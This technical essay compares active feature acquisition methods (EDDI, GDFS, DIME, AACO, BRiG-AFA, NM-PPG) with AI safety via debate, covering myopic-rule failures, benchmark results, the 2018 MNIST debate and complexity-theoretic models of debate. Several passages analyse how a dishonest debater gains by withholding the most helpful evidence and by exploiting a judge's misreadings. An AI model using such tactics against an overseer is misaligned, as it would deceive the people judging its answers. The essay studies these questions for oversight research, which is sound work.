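Valuing each feature separately fails completely when features are informative only in combination. Suppose two bits are independent fair coin tosses and the answer is their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. Seeing either bit alone leaves the answer at even odds, so each has zero mutual information with the answer and zero expected error reduction. A judge who uses either measure and can see only two pieces of evidence would therefore choose two of the 70% witnesses over the two bits, and reach an accuracy of 0.70 instead of 1.00.

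Golovin and colleagues built a larger example of the same kind to show how badly a one-step rule can do. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely answers, each numbered in binary with ten digits, and a hidden bit v. One test reveals v. Ten others each show whether a particular digit of the answer's number equals v. Each of these eleven tests gives no information about the answer by itself, but together they identify it. There are also slow tests, each of which checks whether the answer is one particular number. A one-step rule assigns value only to the slow tests and needs about 512 of them on average, whereas the other eleven tests would be enough. The same is true of any rule that scores a test only by its immediate effect on the probabilities of the answers, including mutual information and value of information.

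Schütz and colleagues designed a less extreme example, a synthetic dataset called CUBE-NM. Each case has one of eight answers and n blocks of ten cells. Only one block is live, and its cells follow a pattern that identifies the answer. Every cell in the other blocks is 0.5. A separate context feature indicates which block is live. This feature has no mutual information with the answer, because every block is equally likely to be live whatever the answer is.

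The best policy reads the context feature first and then an average of 2.25 cells from the live block, for an average total of 3.25 features. The myopic rule skips the context feature and searches for the live block by reading the same position in one block after another until it finds a value other than 0.5 or runs out of blocks. With n blocks, this search takes p(n + 1)/2 + (1 − p)n reads on average, where p is the probability that the live block has such a value at that position. At the first position p is 3/8, so with three blocks the search takes an average of 2.625 reads, and the rule must often repeat it at another position. Schütz and colleagues prove that, without noise and with equal costs, the myopic rule needs 13(2n + 1)/16 features on average.

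| Number of contexts (n) | Myopic rule | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4.06 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 5.69 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 8.94 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 17.06 | 3.25 |

In the worst case with three contexts, the myopic rule needs nine features and the best policy four.

One remedy is to score features in groups. A judge that computed the mutual information between each pair of features and the label would find that the two XOR bits together give one bit of information about the label. But the number of groups grows quickly with the number of features. The 784 pixels of an MNIST image already form 306,936 pairs.

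*When Does Synergy Help Active Feature Acquisition?* (Li, Bouma and Dhali, 2026) tested a rule that compares single features with pairs. The synthetic data had 24 features, including a special pair that took 6 units of budget to acquire. The researchers varied how closely the pair behaved like XOR. With a budget of 8, the rule's average lead over three other methods grew from 0.7 percentage points when the pair's effects were additive to 7.7 points when they were pure XOR. With budgets of 3 and 5, the rule trailed the other methods on pure XOR by 5.1 and 5.7 points, because it pursued a pair it could not complete within the budget. When the researchers blocked pairs that exceeded the budget, the rule led by more than 6 points at both budgets.

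Scoring pairs made little difference on most of the real datasets that Li and colleagues tried. Schütz and colleagues also found that planning ahead gave little advantage on many real datasets. The one-step rule can fail badly, but so far the clearest failures come from data that researchers constructed to make it fail.

### Cutting edges

Golovin and colleagues proposed a different fix, which keeps the one-step rule but changes what it measures. Their criterion, equivalence class edge cutting (EC²), takes every complete pattern of feature values that a case could have and groups the patterns by the answer they support. It then draws an edge between every two patterns that support different answers, weighted by the product of their probabilities. Seeing a feature cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two patterns. The judge picks the feature with the largest expected weight of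 cut edges per unit of cost, and stops when no edges remain, because all the surviving patterns then support the same answer.

The XOR example has four patterns: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The patterns 00 and 11 support the answer 0, and the other two support the answer 1, so there are four edges of equal weight. If the first bit is 0, it rules out 10 and 11 and leaves only the edge between 00 and 01. EC² therefore assigns the first bit a positive value for cutting three of the four edges, even though the answer is still at even odds and the bit's mutual information with it is zero. The second bit cuts the last edge.

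EC² also finds the context feature in CUBE-NM. With three contexts, the context feature cuts 8/9 of the total edge weight, while the best single cell cuts about a third on average. But an irrelevant feature with three equally likely values would also cut 8/9, because it too rules out two-thirds of the patterns. EC² gives credit to any feature that eliminates patterns, so it can choose random features that have nothing to do with the answer.

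The weight of cut edges is adaptive submodular, and Aronsson and colleagues describe EC² and its direct extensions as the only suitable objective known to have this property. Golovin and colleagues used the property to derive a bound on the rule's expected cost of at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the lowest possible cost, where p_min is the probability of the rarest pattern. In 2017, Nan and Saligrama pointed out a flaw in the proof of the general theorem behind this bound. Golovin and Krause now give a corrected theorem in which the logarithmic factor is squared, but whether the original bound holds is still an open problem. The correction does not affect the 1 − 1/e guarantee.

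*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) explains that noisy tests may leave the true cause uncertain even after the judge has run all of them, so some edges between causes can never be cut. Golovin and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping complete sets of test results by the decision each set would lead to. The judge then aims for the decision it would make after seeing every result, which may still be wrong.

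### What a debater maximises

A debater has seen the feature and has a claim to defend. If it considers one feature at a time, its natural criterion is the actual shift in the judge's belief towards its claim k:

D_k(a) = P(k | x_S, x_a) − P(k | x_S), with the real value of x_a filled in

A judge cannot use this criterion for features it hasn't seen, because the expected shift in its belief is always zero. If a judge with accurate probabilities expected evidence to raise its belief, it should have raised that belief already. Test B, for example, raises the probability of the favoured answer by 0.1 five times in six and lowers it by 0.5 one time in six, so the shifts average to zero. The judge therefore has to value features by how far they might move its belief in either direction, while the debater cares about the direction.

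The two criteria are nevertheless closely related when the debater's claim is true. Measured in logs, an honest debater's gain is log₂ P(y | x_S, x_a) − log₂ P(y | x_S). Averaging this gain over the possible answers, with the feature's value fixed, gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a belief has moved. Averaging again over the feature's possible values gives the mutual information, which *Learning-To-Measure* (Kobayashi, Jing and colleagues, 2026) defines in this way. For test A, the divergence is 0.322 bits if the probability rises to 1.0 and 0.151 bits if it falls to 0.6, and the average of the two is 0.236 bits.

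Some acquisition methods use this relationship directly. Aronsson and colleagues describe one by Gadgil and colleagues that computes the honest debater's gain on training cases, where the answer and all the features are available. It then trains a network to predict that gain from only the features the judge has seen so far. If the predictor of the answer is ideal, the network learns the mutual information.

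A judge that relies on mutual information always chooses test A, and one that relies on accuracy always chooses test B. A debater's choice depends on the test results.

| Probability of the favoured answer after test A alone | After test B alone | Debater for the favoured answer shows | Debater for the other answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | A | B |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | A | B |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | B | A |
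| 0.6 | 0.3 | A | B |

If the tests are independent once the answer is known, the results in the second row occur in 3.1% of cases. In these cases, test A proves the favoured answer but test B misleadingly suggests the other one, so a judge that chooses test B gets them wrong. A helpful selector that sees both results, but does not know the answer, would show test A instead and raise accuracy from 0.867 to 0.898.

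The judge and the debater rank evidence in the same order when its strength doesn't depend on what it shows. Suppose several independent witnesses have different known reliabilities and the two answers start at even odds. A witness who is right with probability r shifts the log-odds by ln(r/(1 − r)) toward the answer they support. The judge knows in advance how strong each statement will be, but not which side it will support, so it calls the most reliable witness first. Each debater also starts with the most reliable witness, but leaves out those who support the other side.

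The rankings differ when a feature is usually uninformative but occasionally decisive. Suppose the two answers are equally likely, and a test proves which is right in 2% of cases and is blank in the rest. The test's mutual information is 0.02 bits, so the judge would prefer a witness who is right 70% of the time, whose mutual information is 0.119 bits. An honest debater would show the test in the 2% of cases where it is conclusive. This is also why informed selection gained so much in the example with one decisive cell.

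They also differ on features that mainly help with the search. The context feature in CUBE-NM is the best one for the judge to acquire first, but a debater can already see which block is live and can often reveal an informative cell from it immediately. Without noise, a value other than 0.5 can only come from the live block, so the judge doesn't need the context to interpret it.

A debater that sees the features can still be short-sighted. In the XOR example, either bit alone leaves the judge's belief unchanged, whatever its value, so a debater that scored one bit at a time would find both useless. It has to consider the bits together. The players in the 2018 game could consider pixels together because their search scored complete sets of them.

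When there are only two answers, a debater arguing for the false one ranks evidence in the reverse order of an honest debater, since any shift towards one answer is a shift away from the other. The dishonest debater therefore gains most by leaving out the evidence that would help the judge most.

A debater can also exploit the judge's mistakes more precisely than a judge choosing evidence alone would trigger them. If the judge misreads a feature only when it has certain values, a judge that chooses the feature before seeing it will misread it only as often as those values occur. A debater can check whether the feature has one of those values in the current case, and can do the same for every other feature it can reveal.

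## How accurate can a judge become by choosing its own evidence?

Systems for active feature acquisition have two parts. A predictor f(S, x_S) estimates the answer from the features acquired so far. A policy π(S, x_S) uses the same features to decide whether to acquire another, and which one. The predictor corresponds to the judge in a debate. Researchers often train it on randomly chosen features, much as Irving and colleagues trained their judge, so that it can make predictions from whatever features the policy acquires. The training cases include every feature and the right answer, and the limit on features applies only to new cases.

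Schütz and colleagues write the aim of training as

minimise E[ℓ(f(S, x_S), y) + α c(S)], subject to c(S) ≤ B in every case

Here S is the set of features the policy has acquired when it stops, c(S) is their total cost, and ℓ is the predictor's loss, which is large when the predictor gives the right answer a low probability. B is a hard budget that no case may exceed. The coefficient α creates a soft budget by adding a penalty for each feature, so the policy acquires another only if the expected improvement outweighs the penalty. Most experiments use only one of the two budgets.

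The kind of budget matters when comparing results, because a soft budget lets a policy acquire fewer features in easy cases and more in hard ones. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients*, prove that the best soft-budget policy does at least as well as the best hard-budget policy with the same average cost. On a noisy version of CUBE-NM, the synthetic dataset with a context feature, their method reached 94.5% accuracy at an average cost of 4.61. With a hard budget of 5 it reached 86.5%, and it needed a hard budget of 7 to reach 94.9%. In the 2018 debates, the judge saw exactly four or six pixels of every image, so hard-budget results are the fairer comparison.

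Acquiring features is a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choices. The state is the set of features seen so far and their values. Each acquisition gives a reward of −αc_a, and stopping gives a reward of minus the predictor's loss. An exact solution would have to cover every state, which is infeasible for images because a 784-pixel image has about 3 × 10¹⁴ possible sets of six pixels, before counting their values.

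### How the methods choose

The simplest method acquires the same features in every case. Researchers can rank features with a permutation test, in which they replace one feature's values with values from other cases, measure how far the predictor's accuracy falls, and repeat this for each feature. A concrete autoencoder instead selects the whole set at once, using a selection layer trained together with a classifier.

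A policy that chooses each pixel based on what the earlier ones showed can draw on up to 63 different pixels across images, while still reading only six per image. A fixed set uses the same six every time. If each pixel reads as ink or no ink, the policy has one possible first pixel, up to two possible second pixels, up to four possible third pixels, and so on, up to 32 for the sixth.

Three well-known myopic methods are designed to select the feature with the most conditional mutual information, but they estimate it differently. EDDI trains a generative model to fill in hidden features with plausible values, given the visible ones. To score a hidden feature, it draws possible values for that feature, adds each to the visible features, and measures how far the predictor's probabilities move on average.

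GDFS (greedy dynamic feature selection) avoids the simulation by training a second network to choose features. Early in training, this network spreads weight over several features, and the predictor receives part of each. Training shifts the weights to reduce the predictor's loss and gradually concentrates them on a single feature. With an ideal predictor, this method amounts to choosing features by mutual information.

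DIME, a method by Gadgil and colleagues, learns to predict an honest debater's gain using only the visible features. Unlike GDFS, it estimates the gain from each hidden feature, so the policy can divide that gain by the feature's cost or stop when no feature is worth its cost.

JAFA (joint active feature acquisition) uses reinforcement learning to improve its policy for acquiring features by trial and error. For each feature it could acquire next, it learns from training cases to estimate the total reward from that point to the end of the case. The estimate can therefore include the benefit of a later feature that the first one makes useful. JAFA trains its classifier at the same time, so the rewards change while it is learning the policy. Schütz and colleagues often saw accuracy fall at the start of this joint training.

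AACO, which approximates an "acquisition-conditioned oracle", chooses features without training a policy. It finds training cases similar to the current one on the visible features. It then samples many sets of hidden features and calculates how well the predictor would do on those similar cases if it could also see each set. AACO acquires one feature from the best set and repeats the search with the new value included. Because it scores whole sets, it can identify features that are useful only in combination. But it scores each set as if it had to acquire all of it without changing plan, so it undervalues features that mainly help it decide what to acquire next.

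Feng, Li and Li (2026), in *BRiG-AFA*, deal with this by working backwards from the last purchase. They freeze a predictor trained on random subsets and then train one network for each number of purchases left. The first network, Q₁, estimates the predictor's loss if it sees feature a and then has to answer. Each later network builds on the one before:

Q_r(x_S, a) ≈ E[min over a′ of Q_{r−1}(x_S and x_a, a′)]

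The minimum is inside the expectation, so the next choice can depend on the observed value of feature a. With three purchases left, the policy uses Q₃, then Q₂, then Q₁.

*Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Four cells each contain a random 0 or 1, and a pointer shows which cell holds the answer. The table gives the judge's chance of error if it looks first at either the pointer or a cell, then chooses the best place to look second.

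| First look | Error after one look | Lowest error after two looks |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer | 0.500 | 0 |
| Any cell | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Q₁ corresponds to the middle column, so a judge using a one-step rule opens a cell first. Q₂ corresponds to the last column, where the pointer is the better first choice. A judge that starts with a cell gains nothing from its second look, whichever feature it chooses. It needs 2.75 looks on average to be certain of the answer, compared with 2 if it starts with the pointer.

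The methods also differ in when they do their computing.

| Method | What researchers train | Work for each choice on a new case | Looks ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | A ranking or a selection layer | None | No |
| EDDI | A generative model and a predictor | Simulated values for every hidden feature | No |
| GDFS | A predictor and a selection network | One network pass | No |
| DIME | A predictor and a value network | One network pass | No |
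| JAFA | A classifier and a reward estimator | One network pass | Yes |
| AACO | A predictor only | A search through training cases and sampled sets | Partly |
| BRiG-AFA | A predictor and one network per remaining purchase | One network pass per hidden feature | Yes |

JAFA took the most computing time overall in Schütz and colleagues' measurements. EDDI is slow on new cases. Li and colleagues ran it with 128 simulated values per feature and did not test it on their three larger tabular datasets because a full evaluation would have taken too long. BRiG-AFA would need 4,689 network passes to choose six of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. The 2018 debaters used much more computation, running 10,000 rollouts before every move.

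### When planning ahead pays

AFABench, a benchmark by Schütz and colleagues, covers four synthetic datasets and nine real ones, including medical records, bank marketing data, particle physics measurements and images. In the main comparisons, all the policies use the same external classifier.

The myopic methods were often among the best. Looking ahead had a clear advantage under soft budgets on CUBE-NM, on data from an HIV drug trial and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. AACO did well on all three, and the reinforcement-learning methods generally did not match it. This advantage of looking ahead was smaller under hard budgets. A fixed set was among the top performers on the diabetes, bank marketing and intensive-care datasets, so choosing case by case does not always help.

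Reinforcement learning could in principle find the best policy, but its results varied widely between runs. On CUBE-NM, opportunistic learning (OL) consistently learned to acquire the context feature, though not always first, while JAFA never acquired it. Schütz and colleagues gave every reinforcement-learning method the same 10,000 training batches and tuned the settings only lightly, so longer training or more careful tuning might have narrowed the differences.

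In the benchmark, EDDI also performed about as well as GDFS and DIME, although earlier studies had found it much weaker. In most cases, it chose better features when it evaluated the simulated values with the external classifier instead of its own. A judge that chooses its own evidence therefore relies on its own competence both to decide what to look at and to interpret what it finds.

Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani later compared eight methods on twelve datasets. Their own method, NM-PPG, uses training cases that include every feature, so the effect of revealing any feature is already known. The only obstacle to ordinary gradient training is that each feature is either revealed or not. NM-PPG smooths these choices when calculating gradients, which lets it adjust every choice in a sequence according to the final loss. The table shows seven of the eight methods under hard budgets. The scores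 are roughly accuracy averaged over a range of budgets, but two datasets whose answers are very unevenly distributed use a related measure instead.

| Method | Looks ahead? | Four synthetic datasets | Eight real datasets | MNIST alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NM-PPG | Yes | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.726 |
| GSMRL (reinforcement learning with a generative model) | Yes | 0.664 | 0.674 | 0.692 |
| OL | Yes | 0.597 | 0.594 | 0.479 |
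| SEFA | Partly | 0.647 | 0.653 | 0.628 |
| AACO | Partly | 0.443 | 0.629 | 0.681 |
| GDFS | No | 0.480 | 0.686 | 0.723 |
| DIME | No | 0.453 | 0.671 | 0.675 |

NM-PPG, which looks ahead, led the myopic GDFS by almost 19 points on the synthetic datasets, which all contain a context feature that makes myopic choice inefficient. Its lead was 0.3 points on the real datasets and 0.3 on MNIST. Some other methods that look ahead did much worse than GDFS on real data. For images like those in the 2018 experiment, a good myopic policy is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a judge that chooses evidence as well as current methods allow.

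Feng and colleagues report a much larger gain from planning on Fashion-MNIST, where the policy could choose from 20 candidate pixels in each image. With four pixels, BRiG-AFA reached 49.78% accuracy, compared with 39.58% for a version that used Q₁ at every step. The two versions share a predictor, and the planning version did better in all five runs. Its lead was 4.1 points with two pixels, 2.1 with eight and 0.2 with sixteen, when both had chosen most of the available pixels.

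But the one-step version is a weak baseline. Averaged over budgets of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels, it scored 52.57%, almost the same as choosing pixels at random (52.40%). Ranking the pixels once by mutual information did worse than random, at 50.80%. BRiG-AFA averaged 56.07%, 3.7 points above random selection. On Fashion-MNIST with all 784 pixels available, Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani found that GDFS slightly outscored NM-PPG under hard budgets (0.718 against 0.711). So some of the ten-point gain may come from a poor one-step rule rather than a general need to plan.

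BRiG-AFA's other results were mixed. On a synthetic task with a context feature, it led by 4.8 points with two acquisitions and 4.4 with three. On MiniBooNE, a particle physics dataset, it trailed its one-step version by about a point with two or four acquisitions and led by about a point with eight or sixteen. Each network learns from the previous network's estimates, so errors can build up as the policy plans further ahead.

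### When a better score gives worse answers

In a September 2026 study, Li and colleagues tested a rule that scores pairs of features as well as single ones, and they report several failures on real data. On MiniBooNE, the rule chose the same features in every case and did significantly worse than its rivals in 22 of 24 comparisons. On the intensive-care dataset, it led eight other methods by an average of 2.6 points with five features, but its lead fell to 0.5 points with ten, and it trailed by 1.1 with fifteen. Removing the pair scores left the early lead essentially unchanged, so it did not come from finding features that work together.

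The rule never replaces a feature once it is chosen, and allowing replacements afterward usually lowered accuracy. The researchers took the finished sets and swapped features in and out whenever a swap raised the set's total score. Across nine tests, covering three datasets with three budgets each, accuracy fell significantly in seven and did not improve significantly in any.

The total score was a poor guide to what the classifier could use. One flaw is that it counts repeated information more than once, which Li and colleagues illustrate with identical copies of a feature. If each copy alone carries I₀ bits about the answer, M copies together still carry only I₀ bits, but their total score is M × I₀. A search that raises this score can therefore fill the budget with redundant features.

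The same study includes an image test, in which the classifier had to detect whether an MNIST digit contains a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do. Always answering "no loop" would be right 60.4% of the time.

| How the pixels were chosen | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AACO | 62.1% | 62.7% | 73.5% |
| Fixed set, ranked by single-pixel information | 67.1% | 74.4% | 76.6% |
| Fixed set, using pair scores | 70.8% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
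| Adaptive rule with pair scores | 74.8% | 77.6% | 80.5% |
| Fixed set from a concrete autoencoder | 77.1% | 81.0% | 87.5% |

Adapting to the image helped the pair-scoring rule, which beat both fixed sets built from its own scores. But the concrete autoencoder's fixed set beat the adaptive rule at every budget. The autoencoder learned which pixels work well as a group, and this helped more than adapting to each image. Comparing debate with a single adaptive policy could therefore understate how accurate a judge can be when it chooses its own evidence. A fair test should also include a good fixed set.

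The classifier can also limit a policy's accuracy. On MiniBooNE, Li and colleagues kept each policy's features the same and retrained the classifier on the combinations that the policies had acquired. This removed much of the pair-scoring rule's deficit, though most comparisons were still significant losses. The frozen judge of 2018 may have been limited in a similar way.

### Beside the 2018 debate

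None of these acquisition experiments included a debate, so the closest available figures come from different tasks.

| Experiment | Possible answers | Pixels shown | Baseline | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST debate, no precommitment | 10 | 4 | 48.2% (random ink pixels) | 59.7% |
| MNIST debate, no precommitment | 10 | 6 | 59.4% (random ink pixels) | 74.4% |
| MNIST digits, adaptive choice | 10 | Up to 20 (average along the way) | 66.1% (random order) | About 76% |
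| MNIST loops, fixed set | 2 | 5 | 60.4% (commoner answer) | 77.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adaptive choice | 10 | 4 | 39.6% (one-step rule) | 49.8% |

The third row comes from Norcliffe and colleagues, who measured accuracy after each new feature and averaged the results. Their method, SEFA, turns the features into an internal code, samples many possible contents for the hidden parts, and picks the feature that matters most to the most likely answers across those samples. Two variants of SEFA averaged 76.2% on MNIST, slightly more than the full version.

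Their other results were lower. Pixels in random order gave 66.1% accuracy, a fixed order 70.8%, DIME 73.1%, GDFS 73.2% and OL 74.0%. Knowing which pixels usually matter added 4.7 points, and reacting to the image added two to five more. However, each adaptive method uses its own predictor, so some of the second gain may come from better prediction rather than better choice of pixels. EDDI scored 57.2%, well below random order, which shows how much a poor predictor can reduce accuracy.

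OL was the second-best method in that test but the worst of the eight in Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani's MNIST comparison. The number of pixels available may explain the difference. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani offered all 784, whereas Norcliffe and colleagues' benchmark supplies a fixed set of 20 candidates for Fashion-MNIST. The high score for random order suggests that Norcliffe and colleagues also narrowed the choice on MNIST, which would mean that part of the selection had been done before any policy began.

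We can't tell from SEFA's lead over random order how much of debate's gain a judge could have obtained alone, even though that lead, about ten points, is similar to debate's like-for-like gains of 11.5 and 15.0 points. Norcliffe and colleagues' average includes budgets of up to 20 pixels, and larger budgets raise accuracy for every method, which leaves less room for good choices to matter. SEFA's lead at exactly four or six pixels could therefore be larger or smaller than the average.

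Limiting the 2018 experiment to ink pixels also skews the comparison. Ink covers roughly a fifth of a typical MNIST image, so six pixels drawn at random from the whole image would include only about one with ink. The random baseline of 59.4% therefore already reflects some informed selection.

The judges differ too. Each 2018 judge handled only one budget, and its convolutional network could use an image's layout. AFABench uses a plainer network that receives the pixels as a list and has to handle many budgets. During its training on MNIST, between 75% and 99% of the pixels were hidden, so even the sparsest batches showed about eight pixels per image. Budgets of four and six pixels are at the edge of that training range.

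Results with patches are even harder to compare. AFABench divides each photograph in its Imagenette dataset into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Four patches contain 1,024 pixels, more than an entire MNIST image.

These experiments have no real counterpart to the precommitted debates, which produced the headline figures. Like those debates, the loop test has two possible answers, but each answer covers several digits. A judge that knew it had to separate a 4 from a 9 could look directly at the gap at the top of the 4, but none of the acquisition policies received such a hint.

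The 2018 judge could not choose its own pixels without retraining either, because it was never trained on revealed black pixels. A direct test would need a new judge, trained on random pixels that include the background and then frozen. The fixed set, the adaptive policy and the debaters would each give that judge the same number of pixels, and the debaters could also reveal black ones. For the precommitted game, the adaptive policy would also need the two disputed digits as input. A myopic policy such as GDFS would probably be enough, because planning ahead added so little on MNIST.

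## What does an opponent add in theory?

A judge choosing its own evidence is limited by what it can guess about features it hasn't seen. The theoretical case for an opponent instead concerns questions where even the best selection of evidence short enough for the judge to read wouldn't prove the answer. Irving and colleagues make this case using computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them.

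### Certificates and challenges

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A judge working alone computes H(q) for a question q, and the questions it can answer form the class P.

A single adviser can help by supplying a certificate x, which the judge checks by computing H(q, x). The answer is yes if some certificate passes the check, written ∃x H(q, x). These questions form the class NP. An example is whether a very large number has a divisor in a certain range. Finding the divisor may be hard, but checking it takes one division. Even a dishonest adviser cannot produce a divisor that doesn't exist, so an opponent adds nothing for questions of this kind.

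Now suppose a hidden grid of 0s and 1s has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and the question is whether any row is all 1s. Alice argues that one is and names a row. Bob then names a column. The judge looks at the cell where they cross and sides with Alice if it contains a 1. If an all-1 row exists, Alice names it and Bob cannot find a 0 in it. If none exists, any row Alice names contains a 0, and Bob names the column where it appears. The judge gets the right answer in either case by looking at one of the million cells.

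A lone adviser could also name a row and show one cell, but it would pick a cell containing a 1, and almost any row has one. To convince a judge that didn't trust it, the adviser would have to show all 1,000 cells in the row. Bob contributes only a choice of evidence, but the judge can rely on that choice because Bob wanted to find a 0. In symbols, Alice wins if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where x is her row and y is Bob's column. If row and column names are n bits long, the row has 2ⁿ cells, and showing them all quickly becomes impossible as n grows.

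Further turns extend the pattern.

| What the judge receives | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | H(q) | P |
| One certificate | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| One claim and one challenge | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number of turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe it is larger than NP.

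In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks which half to dispute.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How she divides it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
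| 14–15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up and that 15 is 3 × 5. Doubling the range adds only one row, so 100 rows would cover the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰. If Alice could choose which half to examine, she would always pick one where her claim was true. If the judge chose by tossing a coin each time, the judge would reach her single false claim with probability 1/16, or 1/2¹⁰⁰ in the larger range.

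The argument assumes that H always judges the last disputed point correctly and is swayed only by the rules of the game. It also assumes optimal play, meaning Bob always finds a winning challenge if one exists, even among exponentially many. Irving and colleagues place no limit on the debaters' computing power and describe the results as analogies only. They do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE, and they leave open whether people judge well enough for the argument to apply.

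### One adviser and random checks

A single adviser can reach PSPACE too, if the judge can ask it unpredictable questions. *The Revitalized Relationship Between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP, and PSpace* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) dates this result to 1990. So reaching PSPACE does not by itself show that debate needs an opponent.

The one-adviser method requires a full mathematical description of the computation the judge checks. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain that the method therefore fails when the computation consults an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Human judgment is such a black box, since nobody can write it as a formula. Debate still works for PSPACE computations that consult an oracle. The hidden grid shows why, since Bob can point to a 0 even if nobody knows a rule that generated the grid.

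Chen and colleagues nevertheless identify two cases in which one adviser is enough. In the first, the computation is robust, meaning that its result would stay the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers were wrong. An adviser can therefore change the result only by falsifying more than that fraction. In one of their protocols, the adviser commits to all the answers in advance and the judge checks 2/ε of them at random. If ε is 5%, the judge makes 40 checks, and the chance that they all miss the false answers is less than 14%. The adviser also has to prove that the rest of the computation follows from those answers.

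In the second case, the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a single random check almost always exposes a lie. There is no reason to expect human judgment to have this structure. Robustness is more plausible, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that depended on every one of their answers would be unreliable. An opponent therefore adds most when one hidden error would change the result and random checks would probably miss it.

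### Debates that only reveal features

The grid and the primes involve claims that an opponent can challenge. In the 2018 digit game, the players made no claims beyond naming a digit. Kovařík and Carey built a mathematical model of debates like that game, called feature debate.

In this model, a world w is a list of features with values between 0 and 1, and the question asks for the value of a function f(w), also between 0 and 1. Both debaters see w and state answers a₁ and a₂ at the same time. A coin toss decides who goes first, and they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. They can't misreport a feature, because the judge could check it and penalise the lie. The judge knows f and how likely each world is, and its final belief is the average of f over the worlds that fit the revealed features:

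f̂ = E[f | revealed features]

The judge is naive, so it ignores the fact that the debaters choose evidence strategically. The first debater's payoff is |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, where f̂ is the judge's belief and a₁ and a₂ are the first and second debaters' answers. The second debater's payoff is the negative of that, so each wants the judge's belief to be closer to its own answer than to its rival's.

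The debater with the higher answer therefore tries to raise f̂ and the other tries to lower it. Perfect play leads to one of two final beliefs, depending on who moves first:

L = max min … max min f̂ (the raiser moves first and the lowerer last)

U = min max … min max f̂ (the lowerer moves first and the raiser last)

L, the final belief when the raiser moves first, is never greater than U, the final belief when the lowerer moves first, because moving last is an advantage. Suppose each side picks one feature, and let φ(i, j) be the belief after the raiser picks i and the lowerer picks j. If i\* is the raiser's best opening and j\* is the lowerer's best opening, then L = min over j of φ(i\*, j) ≤ φ(i\*, j\*) ≤ max over i of φ(i, j\*) = U.

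A debater's best answers are exactly those between L and U. Suppose L is 0.3 and U is 0.7, and the debaters answer 0.4 and 0.6. Whoever moves last pulls the judge's belief to their own end of the range and gains 0.2, so each debater averages zero over the coin toss that decides the order. A debater who answered 0.8 against a rival's 0.4 would gain 0.2 when moving last but lose 0.4 when moving first, for an average loss of 0.1. The debate can therefore produce any answer between 0.3 and 0.7, and if the truth is 0.6, that answer can be off by as much as 0.3. In general, the largest possible error is the greater of |L − f(w)| and |U − f(w)|, where f(w) is the truth.

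A large last-mover advantage is therefore a warning sign. The largest possible error is at least half the gap between L and U, wherever the truth lies. The last mover had such an advantage in the 2018 game without precommitment. But a small gap doesn't guarantee accuracy, because L and U can be equal and still wrong.

Kovařík and Carey prove that debate finds the truth whenever f depends on at most N features, where N is the number of turns each debater gets. The proof doesn't use the opponent. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, and nothing the other reveals can then change the judge's belief. Their guarantee for features of declining importance, where each counts at most half as much as the one before, doesn't need an opponent either. In that case the debaters reveal one binary digit of a feature at a time, and the error is at most V/2^⌊√N⌋, where V limits how much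 the answer can vary. With 16 turns each, the bound is V/16. One debater can ensure this by following a fixed schedule that starts with the most important digits. In both cases, a judge that knew f could do the same without any debaters.

An opponent has a more active role when independent features add up in log-odds, as in the earlier examples of strong and weak evidence. Each debater then reveals its N strongest items, and the judge's final log-odds are

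prior log-odds + the N strongest items for yes − the N strongest items for no

The order of play makes no difference, so L equals U and there is only one best answer to state. If debaters reveal their strongest items first, the judge can sometimes stop early. For example, a side that trails by 2, has three turns left and last revealed an item worth 0.5 can recover at most 1.5, so it cannot catch up. The judge can also calculate the largest possible remaining error. If there are ten relevant features, six have been revealed and neither side's last item was worth more than 0.5, the other four can shift the log-odds by at most 2.

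### Three kinds of hard question

If f depends on N + 1 features, one more than a single debater can reveal, debate can fail completely. Kovařík and Carey show this with two kinds of question and add a third in which the liar can waste the honest debater's time. They did not consider a judge that picks its own features, so the comparisons below with such a judge are original calculations based on their model. This judge gets the whole budget of 2N features and knows f and the prior, but must choose each feature before seeing it.

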